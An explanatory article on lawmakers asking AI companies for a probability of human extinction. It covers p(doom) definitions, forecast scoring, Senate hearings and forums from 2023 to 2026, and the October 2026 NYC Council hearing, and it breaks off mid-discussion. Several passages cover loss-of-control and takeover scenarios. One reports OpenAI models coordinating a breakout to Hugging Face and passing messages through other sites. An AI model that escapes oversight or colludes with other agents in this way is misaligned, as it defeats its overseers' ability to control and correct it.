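# Asking AI companies for a probability of human extinction: what hearings, surveys and forecasts have produced

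## What lawmakers are asking for when they ask for a probability of extinction

On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council questioned staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. None of them could put a number on the worst-case risk, Stan reported in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (2026). Legislators in Washington and London have asked similar questions. The worst case they have in mind is that AI kills everyone, or leaves people alive but no longer in charge. Axios' September 2026 explainer, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes two broad routes to it. People could use a very powerful AI system as a weapon, or they could lose control of the system. Much of the concern is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of intellectual work. Experts disagree about how likely any of this is, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues noted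 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence that over 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide.

A legislator who asks for "the probability" of the worst case does not specify which outcome they mean or what kind of number would count as an answer.

### Extinction and its neighbours

Extinction means the death of every human being. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived. People live in scattered places, and some depend on modern infrastructure much less than others. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain what kills the survivors, as well as what brings down governments and power grids.

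Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", a phrase Carlsmith quotes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). A collapse from which civilisation can never rebuild meets the definition even if people are still alive, but one followed by recovery after 500 years probably does not.

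Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose the ability to decide their own future. They might still be numerous, healthy and rich. In the usual scenario, AI systems seize power suddenly, but *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines newer scenarios in which humans lose influence gradually. Companies and governments hand over one decision after another, each handover looks sensible at the time, and eventually humans have no realistic way to take those decisions back. Carlsmith counts the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans as an existential catastrophe. He rightly makes this a separate premise of his argument, because it is a value judgement that a reader could reject while accepting all the earlier premises.

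Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Official wordings differ, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition in writing on AI or in other safety-critical industries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report is stricter, requiring that systems be outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares these two definitions. In the 2026 edition of the report, regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible", so an episode that people eventually end at great expense still counts. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*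 (2026) notes that even the impossible cases need not kill everyone. They might instead leave humanity marginalized indefinitely.

Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, told the New York City council that he thought it "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that this "could end in human extinction" (Izaguirre, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026). His "more likely than not" applies to loss of control. He gave no probability of extinction in that sentence, so a headline saying he thought extinction was more likely than not would misreport him.

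### The term p(doom)

People who work on AI often use the shorthand p(doom), where p stands for probability. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used it first, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. He wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). His examples included the Doomsday Clock and the astronomer Martin Rees's talk of even odds, so he was referring to the end of the world in general. AI researchers later applied the term to AI, and newspapers began using it in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4.

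P(doom) has no agreed definition. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) lists some of the things people mean by it, including that AI kills us within five to ten years, that AI kills us within 80 to 200 years, that we die shortly after someone builds superintelligence, and about ten more. A reader replied with an imaginary conversation in which Alice says her p(doom) is 90% and Bob says his is 5%. Both think disempowerment very likely, and neither much expects AI to kill everyone. Their numbers differ only because Alice counts disempowerment as doom and Bob does not.

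One person can also give very different probabilities for different versions of the question. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, gave 22% to an AI takeover, 20% to most humans dying within ten years of building powerful AI, and 46% to humanity having somehow irreversibly spoiled its future in that period. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* shows how these answers overlap. The 20% consists of 11% for deaths caused by a takeover and 9% for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war. None of these figures is a probability of extinction, since "most humans" does not mean all humans. A journalist who wanted a single p(doom) from Christiano could quote 20% or 46% with equal justification.

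### What kind of number it is

An airline can estimate the probability of an accident by dividing past accidents by past flights. Extinction by AI has no past cases to count, so a witness who gives a figure for it is giving a subjective probability, a number for how strongly they believe it will happen. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who puts the probability at 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

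Subjective probabilities can still be useful. Weather forecasters and political analysts produce them all the time, and other people can check how good they are. A common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The score is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability, between 0 and 1, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. One score means little, since anybody can be lucky, but the average over several hundred forecasts distinguishes knowledgeable forecasters from the rest. With that many forecasts, people can also check calibration, such as whether it rained on about 80% of the days when the forecaster said 80%.

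This method does not work for extinction. Suppose one witness gives extinction by 2050 a probability of 3.6% and another gives it 30%. If people are still alive in 2051, the witnesses score about 0.001 and 0.09, and the lower forecast scores better. But both witnesses thought survival was more likely than extinction, and survival favours the lower forecast only by 96.4 to 70, or about 1.4 to 1. That is very weak evidence about which witness judged the matter better, and there will be no second trial to add to it. If people are extinct by then, no one will be left to score the forecasts, so a forecaster who always answers zero will get a perfect score whenever this question can be scored.

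A person's probabilities can be checked for consistency before the outcome is known. Their probability of extinction cannot be higher than their probability of existential catastrophe, because every extinction is also an existential catastrophe. Comparing two people's answers can also reveal hidden disagreements. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has put his p(doom) at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, so at least three quarters of the doom he expects is extinction by then. For Christiano, the death of most humans makes up at most 20/46, or about 43%, of the bad futures. Buterin therefore expects a larger share of the bad futures to be fatal, even though Christiano's headline number is much higher.

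People disagree about whether asking for these probabilities is worth the trouble, and pessimists about AI are on both sides. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks extinction very likely, wants people to stop trading such figures. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces a thread in which he objects that people with the same number may have very different pictures of how things work, and that most people lack the training to express the number meaningfully. It also quotes Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, who declined to give an interviewer a figure because he had little confidence in it and thought that asking for figures on the spot made them look more important than they are. The post argues that a rough range is still better than a word like "unlikely", which listeners interpret differently, and one reply calls the probability of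 an AI takeover a perfectly reasonable thing to ask about. Both sides have a point, and they are partly talking about different occasions. Nanda objects to numbers produced in seconds, while the best case for numbers assumes a speaker who has time to say what the number refers to.

### Four things a question has to fix

A witness can give a meaningful number only if the question settles the event, the deadline, the assumptions and whose systems it covers.

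The event is one of the outcomes above, and the member has to say which. The deadline can matter as much. Extinction within ten years and extinction at any time in the future are different propositions, and Sienicki and Sienicki write that neither probability is informative without its time span and its underlying assumptions. (They give no probability of their own, in a paper of some 80 pages.)

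An estimate that rests on an assumption is a conditional probability, the chance of one event if another happens. The most common assumption is that someone builds superintelligence. Another is about what people do to reduce the danger. Christiano put the chance that AI systems built by humans take over at 15%, allowing for realistic efforts to prevent it, and at roughly 50% if nobody made any effort. He added that "no effort" was hard to define. The popular assumption that someone builds superintelligence with present techniques has a similar problem. According to one reply to the post on Yudkowsky, developers will be using different techniques by then, so an estimate based on this assumption could greatly overstate the actual risk.

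Then there is the matter of whose systems. "How likely is your technology to cause human extinction?" could refer to one company's products or to the whole industry's, including those of foreign rivals. Imagine five developers, each with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. All five could truthfully testify to 2% while the public faced nearly five times that. (Real developers copy one another's methods and mistakes, so their risks are unlikely to be independent, and the true total would depend on how closely they move together.)

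A question that specifies all four could be, "What is the probability that AI systems from any developer will kill every human by the end of 2050, if laws and company practices stay as they are?"

An example shows how much the meaning of the question matters. Suppose a witness has settled on three estimates: a 60% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2050, a 30% chance that people lose control of it if someone does, and a 20% chance of extinction if they lose control. A committee member asks her what the risk is.

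| How she understands the question | Calculation | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is extinction? | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 3.6% |
| How likely is extinction if someone builds superintelligence? | 0.3 × 0.2 | 6% |
| How likely is loss of control? | 0.6 × 0.3 | 18% |
| How likely is loss of control if someone builds superintelligence? | 0.3 | 30% |

Her largest answer is more than eight times her smallest, even though her beliefs have not changed. Two witnesses with identical beliefs could answer 3.6% and 30%, leading the committee to think that the experts strongly disagree.

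Even 3.6% is not quite her probability of extinction by 2050, because that year applies only to the building of superintelligence. Loss of control and extinction might follow decades later. The figure also leaves out every other route to extinction. If she thinks there is a further 1% chance that terrorists use a lesser AI system to design a plague that kills everyone, her total is 4.6%. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point, in symbols, that the probability of an outcome by one path is its whole probability only if every other path has a probability of zero, and that anyone who assumes this has to say so openly.

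### How hearings work

Legislators ask these questions in hearings, public sessions where a committee questions witnesses before it drafts a law or while it oversees an industry. Most witnesses attend by invitation. Many committees can also issue a subpoena, a legal order to attend or to produce documents, but they may need a court to enforce it. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not attend the New York hearing despite a subpoena, and the Council's speaker, Julie Menin, planned to take the matter to court, according to Stan.

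The chair may put witnesses under oath, and a witness who then deliberately lies can be prosecuted for perjury. In the United States Congress, a knowingly false statement can be a crime even without an oath. Both rules are hard to enforce when the testimony is a subjective probability. If a witness says 5% but privately believes 20%, probably no one could prove it unless she has given the higher figure elsewhere.

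In the House of Representatives, each member has five minutes to question a witness in the first round, and Senate committees usually allow about the same. The witness's answers count against that time. A member who spends a minute on definitions has used a fifth of it, and a witness who starts to explain why 3.6% and 30% are both true may well be asked for a simple yes or no. Select committees of the British House of Commons tend to question a panel for longer, and seldom put witnesses under oath.

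Companies invited to a hearing usually choose who speaks for them, and they often send policy staff instead of the chief executive. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) lists policy officials from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Anthropic chose Logan Graham, who heads its Frontier Red Team, a group that tests the company's models for dangerous abilities. A policy official can state the company's position on a bill, but a subjective probability is one person's judgment, and the company may have no agreed figure for the official to report.

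Members of Congress can fix some of this after a hearing by sending witnesses written questions, known as questions for the record, and the committee can print the replies with the transcript. A written question can specify the event, the deadline, the assumptions and the systems it covers. The witness has days or weeks to answer instead of seconds, which also gives the company's lawyers time to review the reply.

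## United States Senate hearings and forums, 2023 to 2026

In the spring and summer of 2023, senators asked AI executives about their fears and possible remedies. By December one senator was asking for a probability, and in 2026 another asked a panel of scientists whether Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% was an exaggeration. No AI company executive gave a probability of extinction on the public record of any of the six sessions below. The figures came from professors and one investor.

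| Date | Session | Who spoke for AI companies | Their figures | Figures from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Judiciary subcommittee hearing | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM) | None | None |
| 25 July 2023 | Judiciary subcommittee hearing | Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | None | Yoshua Bengio: the right rules might make a rogue AI 100 times less likely |
| 6 December 2023 | Closed forum | Jared Kaplan (Anthropic), Aleksander Mądry (OpenAI) and others | None in Kaplan's or Mądry's written statement; spoken answers unpublished | Andrew Ng, in writing: a hypothetical 1 in 10 million over 100 years |
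| 8 May 2025 | Commerce Committee hearing | Sam Altman, Brad Smith (Microsoft) and two others | None | No other witnesses |
| 29 April 2026 | Public panel, not a hearing | Nobody | – | Max Tegmark: "a lot higher than 20%"; David Krueger: "higher than 50%" |
| 16 September 2026 | Private briefing | Nobody scheduled | – | Unpublished |

### May 2023: Altman's worst fear

*Oversight of A.I* (2023) is the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record of the first hearing. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was the main witness. Blumenthal read him a line from his 2015 blog post, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs. Blumenthal said jobs were his own biggest nightmare and asked Altman what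 his was.

The 2015 sentence is about human survival, but Blumenthal had suggested that it might refer to jobs, and Altman responded by discussing employment. He talked about which tasks GPT-4 could do and why he expected better jobs to appear. Another witness, the New York University emeritus professor Gary Marcus, told the senators that he doubted employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had not yet said what was.

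Altman then answered that his worst fear was the industry causing "significant harm to the world". He added that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", a line that *OpenAI CEO warns Senate* (Zahn, 2023) used in its headline. The remark could mean anything from mass unemployment to human extinction, and nobody asked Altman which he meant or how likely it was.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, came closer to asking about extinction risk when he told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology, deliberately or not, to "kill all of us". He asked what rules they would write if they were in charge, and no one discussed the probability. Altman proposed a federal agency to license the most capable systems, safety tests (for instance, of whether a model can copy itself and escape), and independent audits.

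Two weeks later Altman signed a one-sentence public statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed it. The statement contains no probability, but a senator who raised extinction after that was only repeating a concern the companies' own leaders had publicly endorsed.

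### July 2023: extinction by name

When the same subcommittee met again on 25 July, Blumenthal said in his opening remarks that the witnesses' written testimony had set out dangers up to "potentially even human extinction". Amodei was the only executive among the three witnesses listed in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023). The others were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, one of the most cited AI researchers, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the field's standard textbook.

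Amodei divided the risks into short, medium and long term. The long-term risks included the possibility that models might threaten humanity once they became truly autonomous. He spent his opening statement on the medium-term risks, particularly biological weapons. He extrapolated from existing systems and said there was a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI could supply the missing steps for a large-scale biological attack. For the risk from autonomous models he gave only a rough date, somewhat later than the biological risk but perhaps not by much.

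Blumenthal asked whether countermeasures were within human reach, but did not ask for a probability. Amodei replied that being able to measure the risk was critical, because without measurement any regulation would be a rubber stamp. That is a reasonable position for someone with no probability to offer, although it puts off giving one until the science of measurement exists.

Bengio said that, by his calculation, the right regulation could reduce the probability of a rogue AI appearing "by maybe a factor of 100", but he did not give the starting probability. If the probability without regulation is 20%, a hundredfold cut leaves 0.2%, and if it is 1%, the cut leaves 0.01%. Legislators can still use the ratio as an estimate of how much a law would achieve, but they cannot use it to decide whether the remaining danger is tolerable.

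Russell estimated that success in building machines that match people in every relevant respect would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, but he gave no comparable figure for failure. He told the senators that nuclear regulators had once required designers to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and had since tightened the standard to once in ten million years. He said engineers can make that calculation because they understand reactors, while the understanding of AI was still in its infancy.

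### December 2023: Schumer asks for p(doom)

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings were too slow for AI, according to *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023), so he held a series of closed meetings instead. The first, on 13 September 2023, brought Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other technology leaders to the Capitol, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. Schumer asked everyone there whether government should have a role in regulating AI. Musk, who was by then running his own AI company, told reporters on his way out that the chance of AI killing everyone was above zero, though he thought it was low. This was the closest any executive came to giving a figure around these sessions.

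The eighth forum, on 6 December, was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) reported, citing people in the room, that Schumer opened it by asking all the participants for their p(doom). One of them called it "kind of surreal" and said that the answers varied widely or that people declined to give one. Schumer confirmed that the subject had come up but would not give his own number.

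Schumer probably added the p(doom) question late or improvised it. It does not appear in his prepared text, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (Schumer 2023), in which he promised a discussion "in concrete and sober terms". Axios defined p(doom) as the probability of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas) "being disastrous for humanity". If Schumer put it that loosely, the participants could have given different answers without disagreeing.

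The Senate's eighth AI forum has no public transcript. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Sen. Chuck Schumer's office, lists 15 outside participants, including Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's head of preparedness, Aleksander Mądry. Nobody has published who gave a probability of human extinction and who declined. Kaplan or Mądry may have given one aloud, so it would be wrong to report that the companies refused.

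The written statements by Kaplan and Mądry are public, and neither includes a probability. Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, wrote that existing systems posed no imminent concern, that making AI safe might turn out to be easy, and that it was crucial to prepare in case it did not. He described Anthropic's plan to impose stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous. Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, came closer to promising a number. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to get past hypothetical scenarios to "measurements and data-driven predictions of catastrophic risk". The work he described would test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or hacking, and forecast how those abilities would grow. Such tests can show that a model could help someone make a pathogen. Calculating the probability of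 human extinction from them would require many further estimates, about who would use the model and what would stop them, and Mądry did not say that OpenAI would make them.

### A sceptic's one in ten million

The most explicit calculation came from a participant who thinks the fear is overblown. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher who runs the venture firm AI Fund, wrote that he could see no plausible path from AI to human extinction. Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, then worked through one path anyway, over 100 years, to show how an estimate could be made:

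- A leading AI system goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 0.1%.
- Other leading AI systems fail to spot it and raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1%.
- The rogue system gains the means to kill every human being, perhaps through nuclear weapons: less than 1%.

Multiplying the three figures gives 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten million. Ng pointed out that, at that rate, this cause would end humanity about once in a billion years on average.

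Ng called the calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable, and it deserves credit for stating them clearly enough to dispute. Most of the dispute concerns the first two steps. Ng supported the 0.1% for the first step by observing that today's systems already know people want them to obey the law and avoid harm, but the estimate has to cover a century of systems that nobody has built yet. The second step requires the probability that the other systems fail *given* that one leading system has already gone wrong. If developers train their systems in similar ways, whatever corrupted the first may well have corrupted the others. Using the same method, someone who put the steps at 10%, 50% and 10% would get one in 200, or 50,000 times Ng's answer.

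Citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Ng also argued that other people's numbers are so high because people overestimate rare and vivid disasters. He wrote that anyone asked about a catastrophe with a 0.0001% chance is likely to give a higher number, and he therefore saw no value in averaging experts' opinions. This is a good reason to distrust a p(doom) that someone produces on the spot, but it cannot show that the true probability is tiny, because the bias would explain the high estimates only if the danger were in fact small.

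Ng wanted Congress to fund agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and to require them to develop realistic scenarios and "quantify the chance of each". He was more enthusiastic about official probabilities than either of the AI developers, even though he expected the figures to be close to zero.

Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, was sceptical of some of the language used about AI. In the briefing she submitted, Omaar (2023) objected to the phrase "God-like AI", which an investor had made popular that spring, as a religious metaphor that polarises the debate and conveys a story instead of facts. She compared the alarm with earlier fears that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth, which did not happen when the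 collider ran.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because physicists had a strong reply to the black-hole fear that has no equivalent for superintelligence. Cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years. Omaar wrote that the absence of a catastrophe does not entitle policymakers to ignore the risk. Some experts warn of it and others dismiss it, and since policymakers "are unable to know which group is right", she argued, they have to contend with the possibility. She gave no figure, but proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life to devise tests for artificial general intelligence and plan what to do if a system passed them.

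Bourgon (2023) argued in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. (MIRI is the institute that Yudkowsky founded.) Attendees described a clear divide to the Washington Examiner for its article *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who helped run the forums, came away wanting a method for measuring levels of risk. Schumer told reporters that some participants were less worried about catastrophe than he had expected. At least some participants gave senators the numbers they had asked for, but those numbers are still not public.

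### May 2025: the race with China

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race". The chair, Texas Republican Ted Cruz, argued for light regulation and warned against following Europe. Altman testified alongside Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the chief executives of the chipmaker AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave. Much of the discussion was about chips, electricity and staying ahead of China.

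Altman, who had asked senators for a licensing agency two years earlier, told them that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. He gave no probability of extinction. He also gave no figure when asked how far ahead of China the United States was, saying that it was hard to say, but not by a huge amount of time.

In a hearing about a race, the main danger is losing, so a slower, safer developer seems like part of the problem. None of the four witnesses had any reason to bring up extinction unprompted, and the panel included no academics to do what Marcus had done in 2023.

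### April 2026: "a lot higher than 20%"

On 29 April 2026, Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, read out Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10 to 20% chance of wiping out humanity, and asked his guests whether people like Hinton were exaggerating. Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied, "They're actually sugar coating it." He thought the risk was likely to be "a lot higher than 20%".

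Sanders held this event himself, though some accounts present it as testimony to a Senate committee. The transcript of the livestream, *LIVE*, has him introducing and questioning the speakers on his own, and *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), by Tsinghua University's I-AIIG, the institute of one of the speakers, describes a "public meeting" that he convened and chaired. (It gives the date as 30 April because it was already 7 a.m. that day in Beijing.) An AI-written summary, Citizen Portal's *Experts tell Senate HELP committee unchecked AI development could threaten humanity* (2026), attributes the questions to members of the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, perhaps because Sanders is its senior member on the Democratic side. Nobody spoke for an AI company at the event, which lasted about 75 minutes and had four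 speakers, all of them researchers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

Tegmark's full sentence gave the probability that "we basically end civilization as we know it" if the world goes ahead with "completely unregulated AI". Sanders had asked about extinction, which is a narrower outcome, and Hinton's figure, at least as Sanders read it out, did not assume a complete absence of regulation. Tegmark could therefore also accept Hinton's 10 to 20% for extinction in a world with some rules. He based his answer on his group's paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

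David Krueger of the University of Montreal gave a higher estimate, saying he believed the risk was "higher than 50%" and adding, "That's if we don't do anything." Later in the evening he said that disaster was not guaranteed on the present course but would probably happen. He also said that Hinton's personal estimate is closer to 50%, and that Hinton lowers it out of respect for other experts who are less worried. If that is right, Hinton's 10 to 20% figure takes account of his colleagues' disagreement and is lower than the estimate he reaches by his own reasoning.

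The two speakers in China gave no probabilities. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, said there was no scientific evidence or practical method for keeping superintelligence safe, and that an AI with a mathematical guarantee of complete safety might be impossible. Sanders asked Xue Lan of Tsinghua University about international cooperation, not the size of the risk. Xue mentioned uncertainty about the risks as one reason governments had cooperated so little.

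Krueger's figure is at least five million times Ng's. Part of the gap arises because they answered different questions. Ng estimated the probability of a single scenario over 100 years, while Krueger gave no deadline and assumed that nobody would act. But most of the gap reflects real disagreement. Ng thought that a leading AI system was very unlikely to go rogue and that others would catch it if it did. Krueger told Sanders that researchers did not know how to give AI systems the right goals, or how to tell whether they had succeeded. A committee could make more progress by asking both men about those two claims before asking for final percentages.

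Sanders said that evening that the Senate had held "no serious discussion about this existential threat". That was somewhat unfair to Schumer, who had devoted a morning to it in 2023, though in private. Sanders asked his question in public and included a figure, so his guests only had to say whether it was too high or too low.

### September 2026: a briefing and a bill

Sanders held his next session in private. On 9 September, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that he would bring together senators of both parties to discuss the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, Hinton, Tegmark and the independent researcher Ajeya Cotra were to speak for an hour on 16 September, and nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was on the list. Cotra had investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models coordinated a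 breakout to reach Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In the week of the announcement, six research groups said that the models had also passed messages through at least ten other sites.

That incident counts against the second step of Ng's calculation, in which other AI systems notice a rogue one and raise the alarm. These agents worked together, and people had to reconstruct what had happened. The evidence is only partial because the agents all came from one developer, while Ng was relying on systems from several.

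By the day of the briefing, AI extinction risk was widely discussed in Washington because Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about it. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reported that Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said Washington needed to wake up, and that Cruz, who had presided over the hearing on the race with China, was now discussing legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks" on daytime television. President Trump said he had no such worries. Two days before the briefing, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) noted that lawmakers had not reached agreement despite the alarm. Commerce Committee members from both parties were negotiating with each other, and OpenAI was the most supportive of the companies.

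Cirrone (2026) interviewed Tegmark after the briefing for *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*. Tegmark called for an AI regulator like the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether drugs are safe enough to sell. No public account exists of what the speakers told the senators, so if Hinton or Tegmark gave a probability, outsiders cannot check what it referred to.

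A week later, on 23 September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced a bill to ban superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* compared to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Someone can support such a ban without settling on a probability of extinction. Krueger had told Sanders in April that even a 10% chance of extinction within ten years would be "insane", and reason enough to stop. An opponent who accepts Ng's figure of one in ten million would see no reason for a ban. The size of the probability matters a good deal in choosing between those positions, but the companies, which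 know the systems best, had still not given the Senate their own estimates in public.

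## New York City Council, October 2026: four companies asked to quantify the risk

Twelve days after Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, publicly asked staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario", Izaguirre reported for the Associated Press. Schumer had asked AI companies a similar question in private. None of the staff gave Menin a number, and OpenAI's representative argued that the number did not matter.

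### The session and the bills

The hearing on 5 October was a Committee of the Whole, in which all 51 council members sit as one committee. The Council had not held one since 2022. Menin chaired it with another member, Carmen De La Rosa, according to Stan. It lasted ten hours and eight minutes and had 106 speakers, according to *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, an online collection from BetaNYC, a civic technology group whose director spoke at the hearing. CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026) reported that the city billed the hearing as the first of its kind in the nation and the world. That claim is too broad, since the Senate had held its first hearing on the dangers of AI more than three years earlier, though it may be true of city councils.

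Cities and states were acting partly because the federal government had not. President Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax", and in late September he signed an agreement with the companies on voluntary steps. "We cannot wait for Washington to act," said Carl Wilson, a council member whose bill would give consumers more information about the safety of AI models.

His bill was one of ten before the Council. Chen reported that the lead bill would stop businesses from marketing, selling or deploying an AI system in the city until a third party had validated it. The system would also need a "kill switch" that a person controls. Other proposals would reward whistleblowers with part of any fines that AI companies pay the city, and let New Yorkers sue a company whose weak safeguards allowed someone to misuse its system. City contractors would have to report AI safety incidents within 24 hours.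 Other measures addressed deceptive deepfakes and AI's effect on jobs.

As Chen describes them, none of these bills depends on the probability of a catastrophe. The lead bill comes closest, because anyone who validates an AI system has to decide how safe it needs to be.

DSA Tech Action Working Group's *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (2026), a guide from local democratic socialists for people who wanted to testify, complained that Menin had called the hearing over claims about extinction "in the distant future" and had then introduced weak bills. It suggested testifying about facial recognition, electricity bills and the use of personal data to set prices. The complaint about priorities is fair up to a point, since a probability of extinction would not help a tenant who cannot pay her electricity bill. But the bills on deepfakes, jobs and lawsuits concern harms that people can suffer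 now.

### Who came, and how

Menin had invited the companies' chief executives, according to the same guide, but the companies sent staff. OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations. Google sent Alice Friend, its global director of AI and emergency technology policy, and Meta sent Shane Cahill, its director of AI policy and legislation. Graham of Anthropic was the only one of the four whose main job is to test models for dangerous abilities, so he was probably the best placed to discuss how anyone might estimate the risk.

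Three former employees of AI companies also testified. Coxon came voluntarily and in person. The Council subpoenaed Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and both testified remotely. The Council rarely issues subpoenas (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*). A willing witness may still prefer a subpoena if they have signed a confidentiality agreement with a former employer.

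SpaceXAI replied to its subpoena but sent nobody to answer Menin's question.

### The replies

Dwyer told Menin, "I don't know." She did not think it mattered whether the chance of something catastrophic going wrong was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". She said companies should not train a model without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control. Menin called this "flippant at best". Dwyer answered that "the percentage chance doesn't matter". She said what matters is the commitment to safety, and that OpenAI had it.

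Cahill told Menin he did not have the precise quantifiable framework in front of him, according to BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’*. Menin said that being unable to quantify the serious risks raised at the hearing was "troubling at best".

Menin's two rebukes are scattered across press reports and are easy to attribute to the wrong company. She directed "flippant" at Dwyer. Izaguirre places the remark between Dwyer's two answers, and NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *AI Leaders Struggle To Address Safety Risks* (2026), a brief AI-assisted summary, also reports that Menin said it to the OpenAI executive. In BKReader's account, "troubling" followed Cahill's answer, although Menin's wording would apply equally to any company that had no figure.

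Anthropic and Google gave no number either, but their replies attracted less attention. Izaguirre quotes nothing from Friend, and quotes Graham only on more general points. Graham welcomed "smart regulation", said that getting AI wrong would have real consequences for individuals, institutions and public trust, and called for relentless work on "the science of mitigating the risks". BetaNYC's transcript covers the whole session and time-stamps each of its 830 speaker turns, but BetaNYC recommends checking any quotation against the video.

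### Was Dwyer's answer flippant?

Dwyer's first answer was better than Menin gave it credit for. A company that refuses to run any risk of 1% or more should make the same decision at 1%, 10% and 20%, so there is little point in arguing about which figure is right. It is easy to see why someone would refuse, since a 1% chance of killing everyone alive amounts, on average, to about 80 million deaths, nearly ten times the population of New York City.

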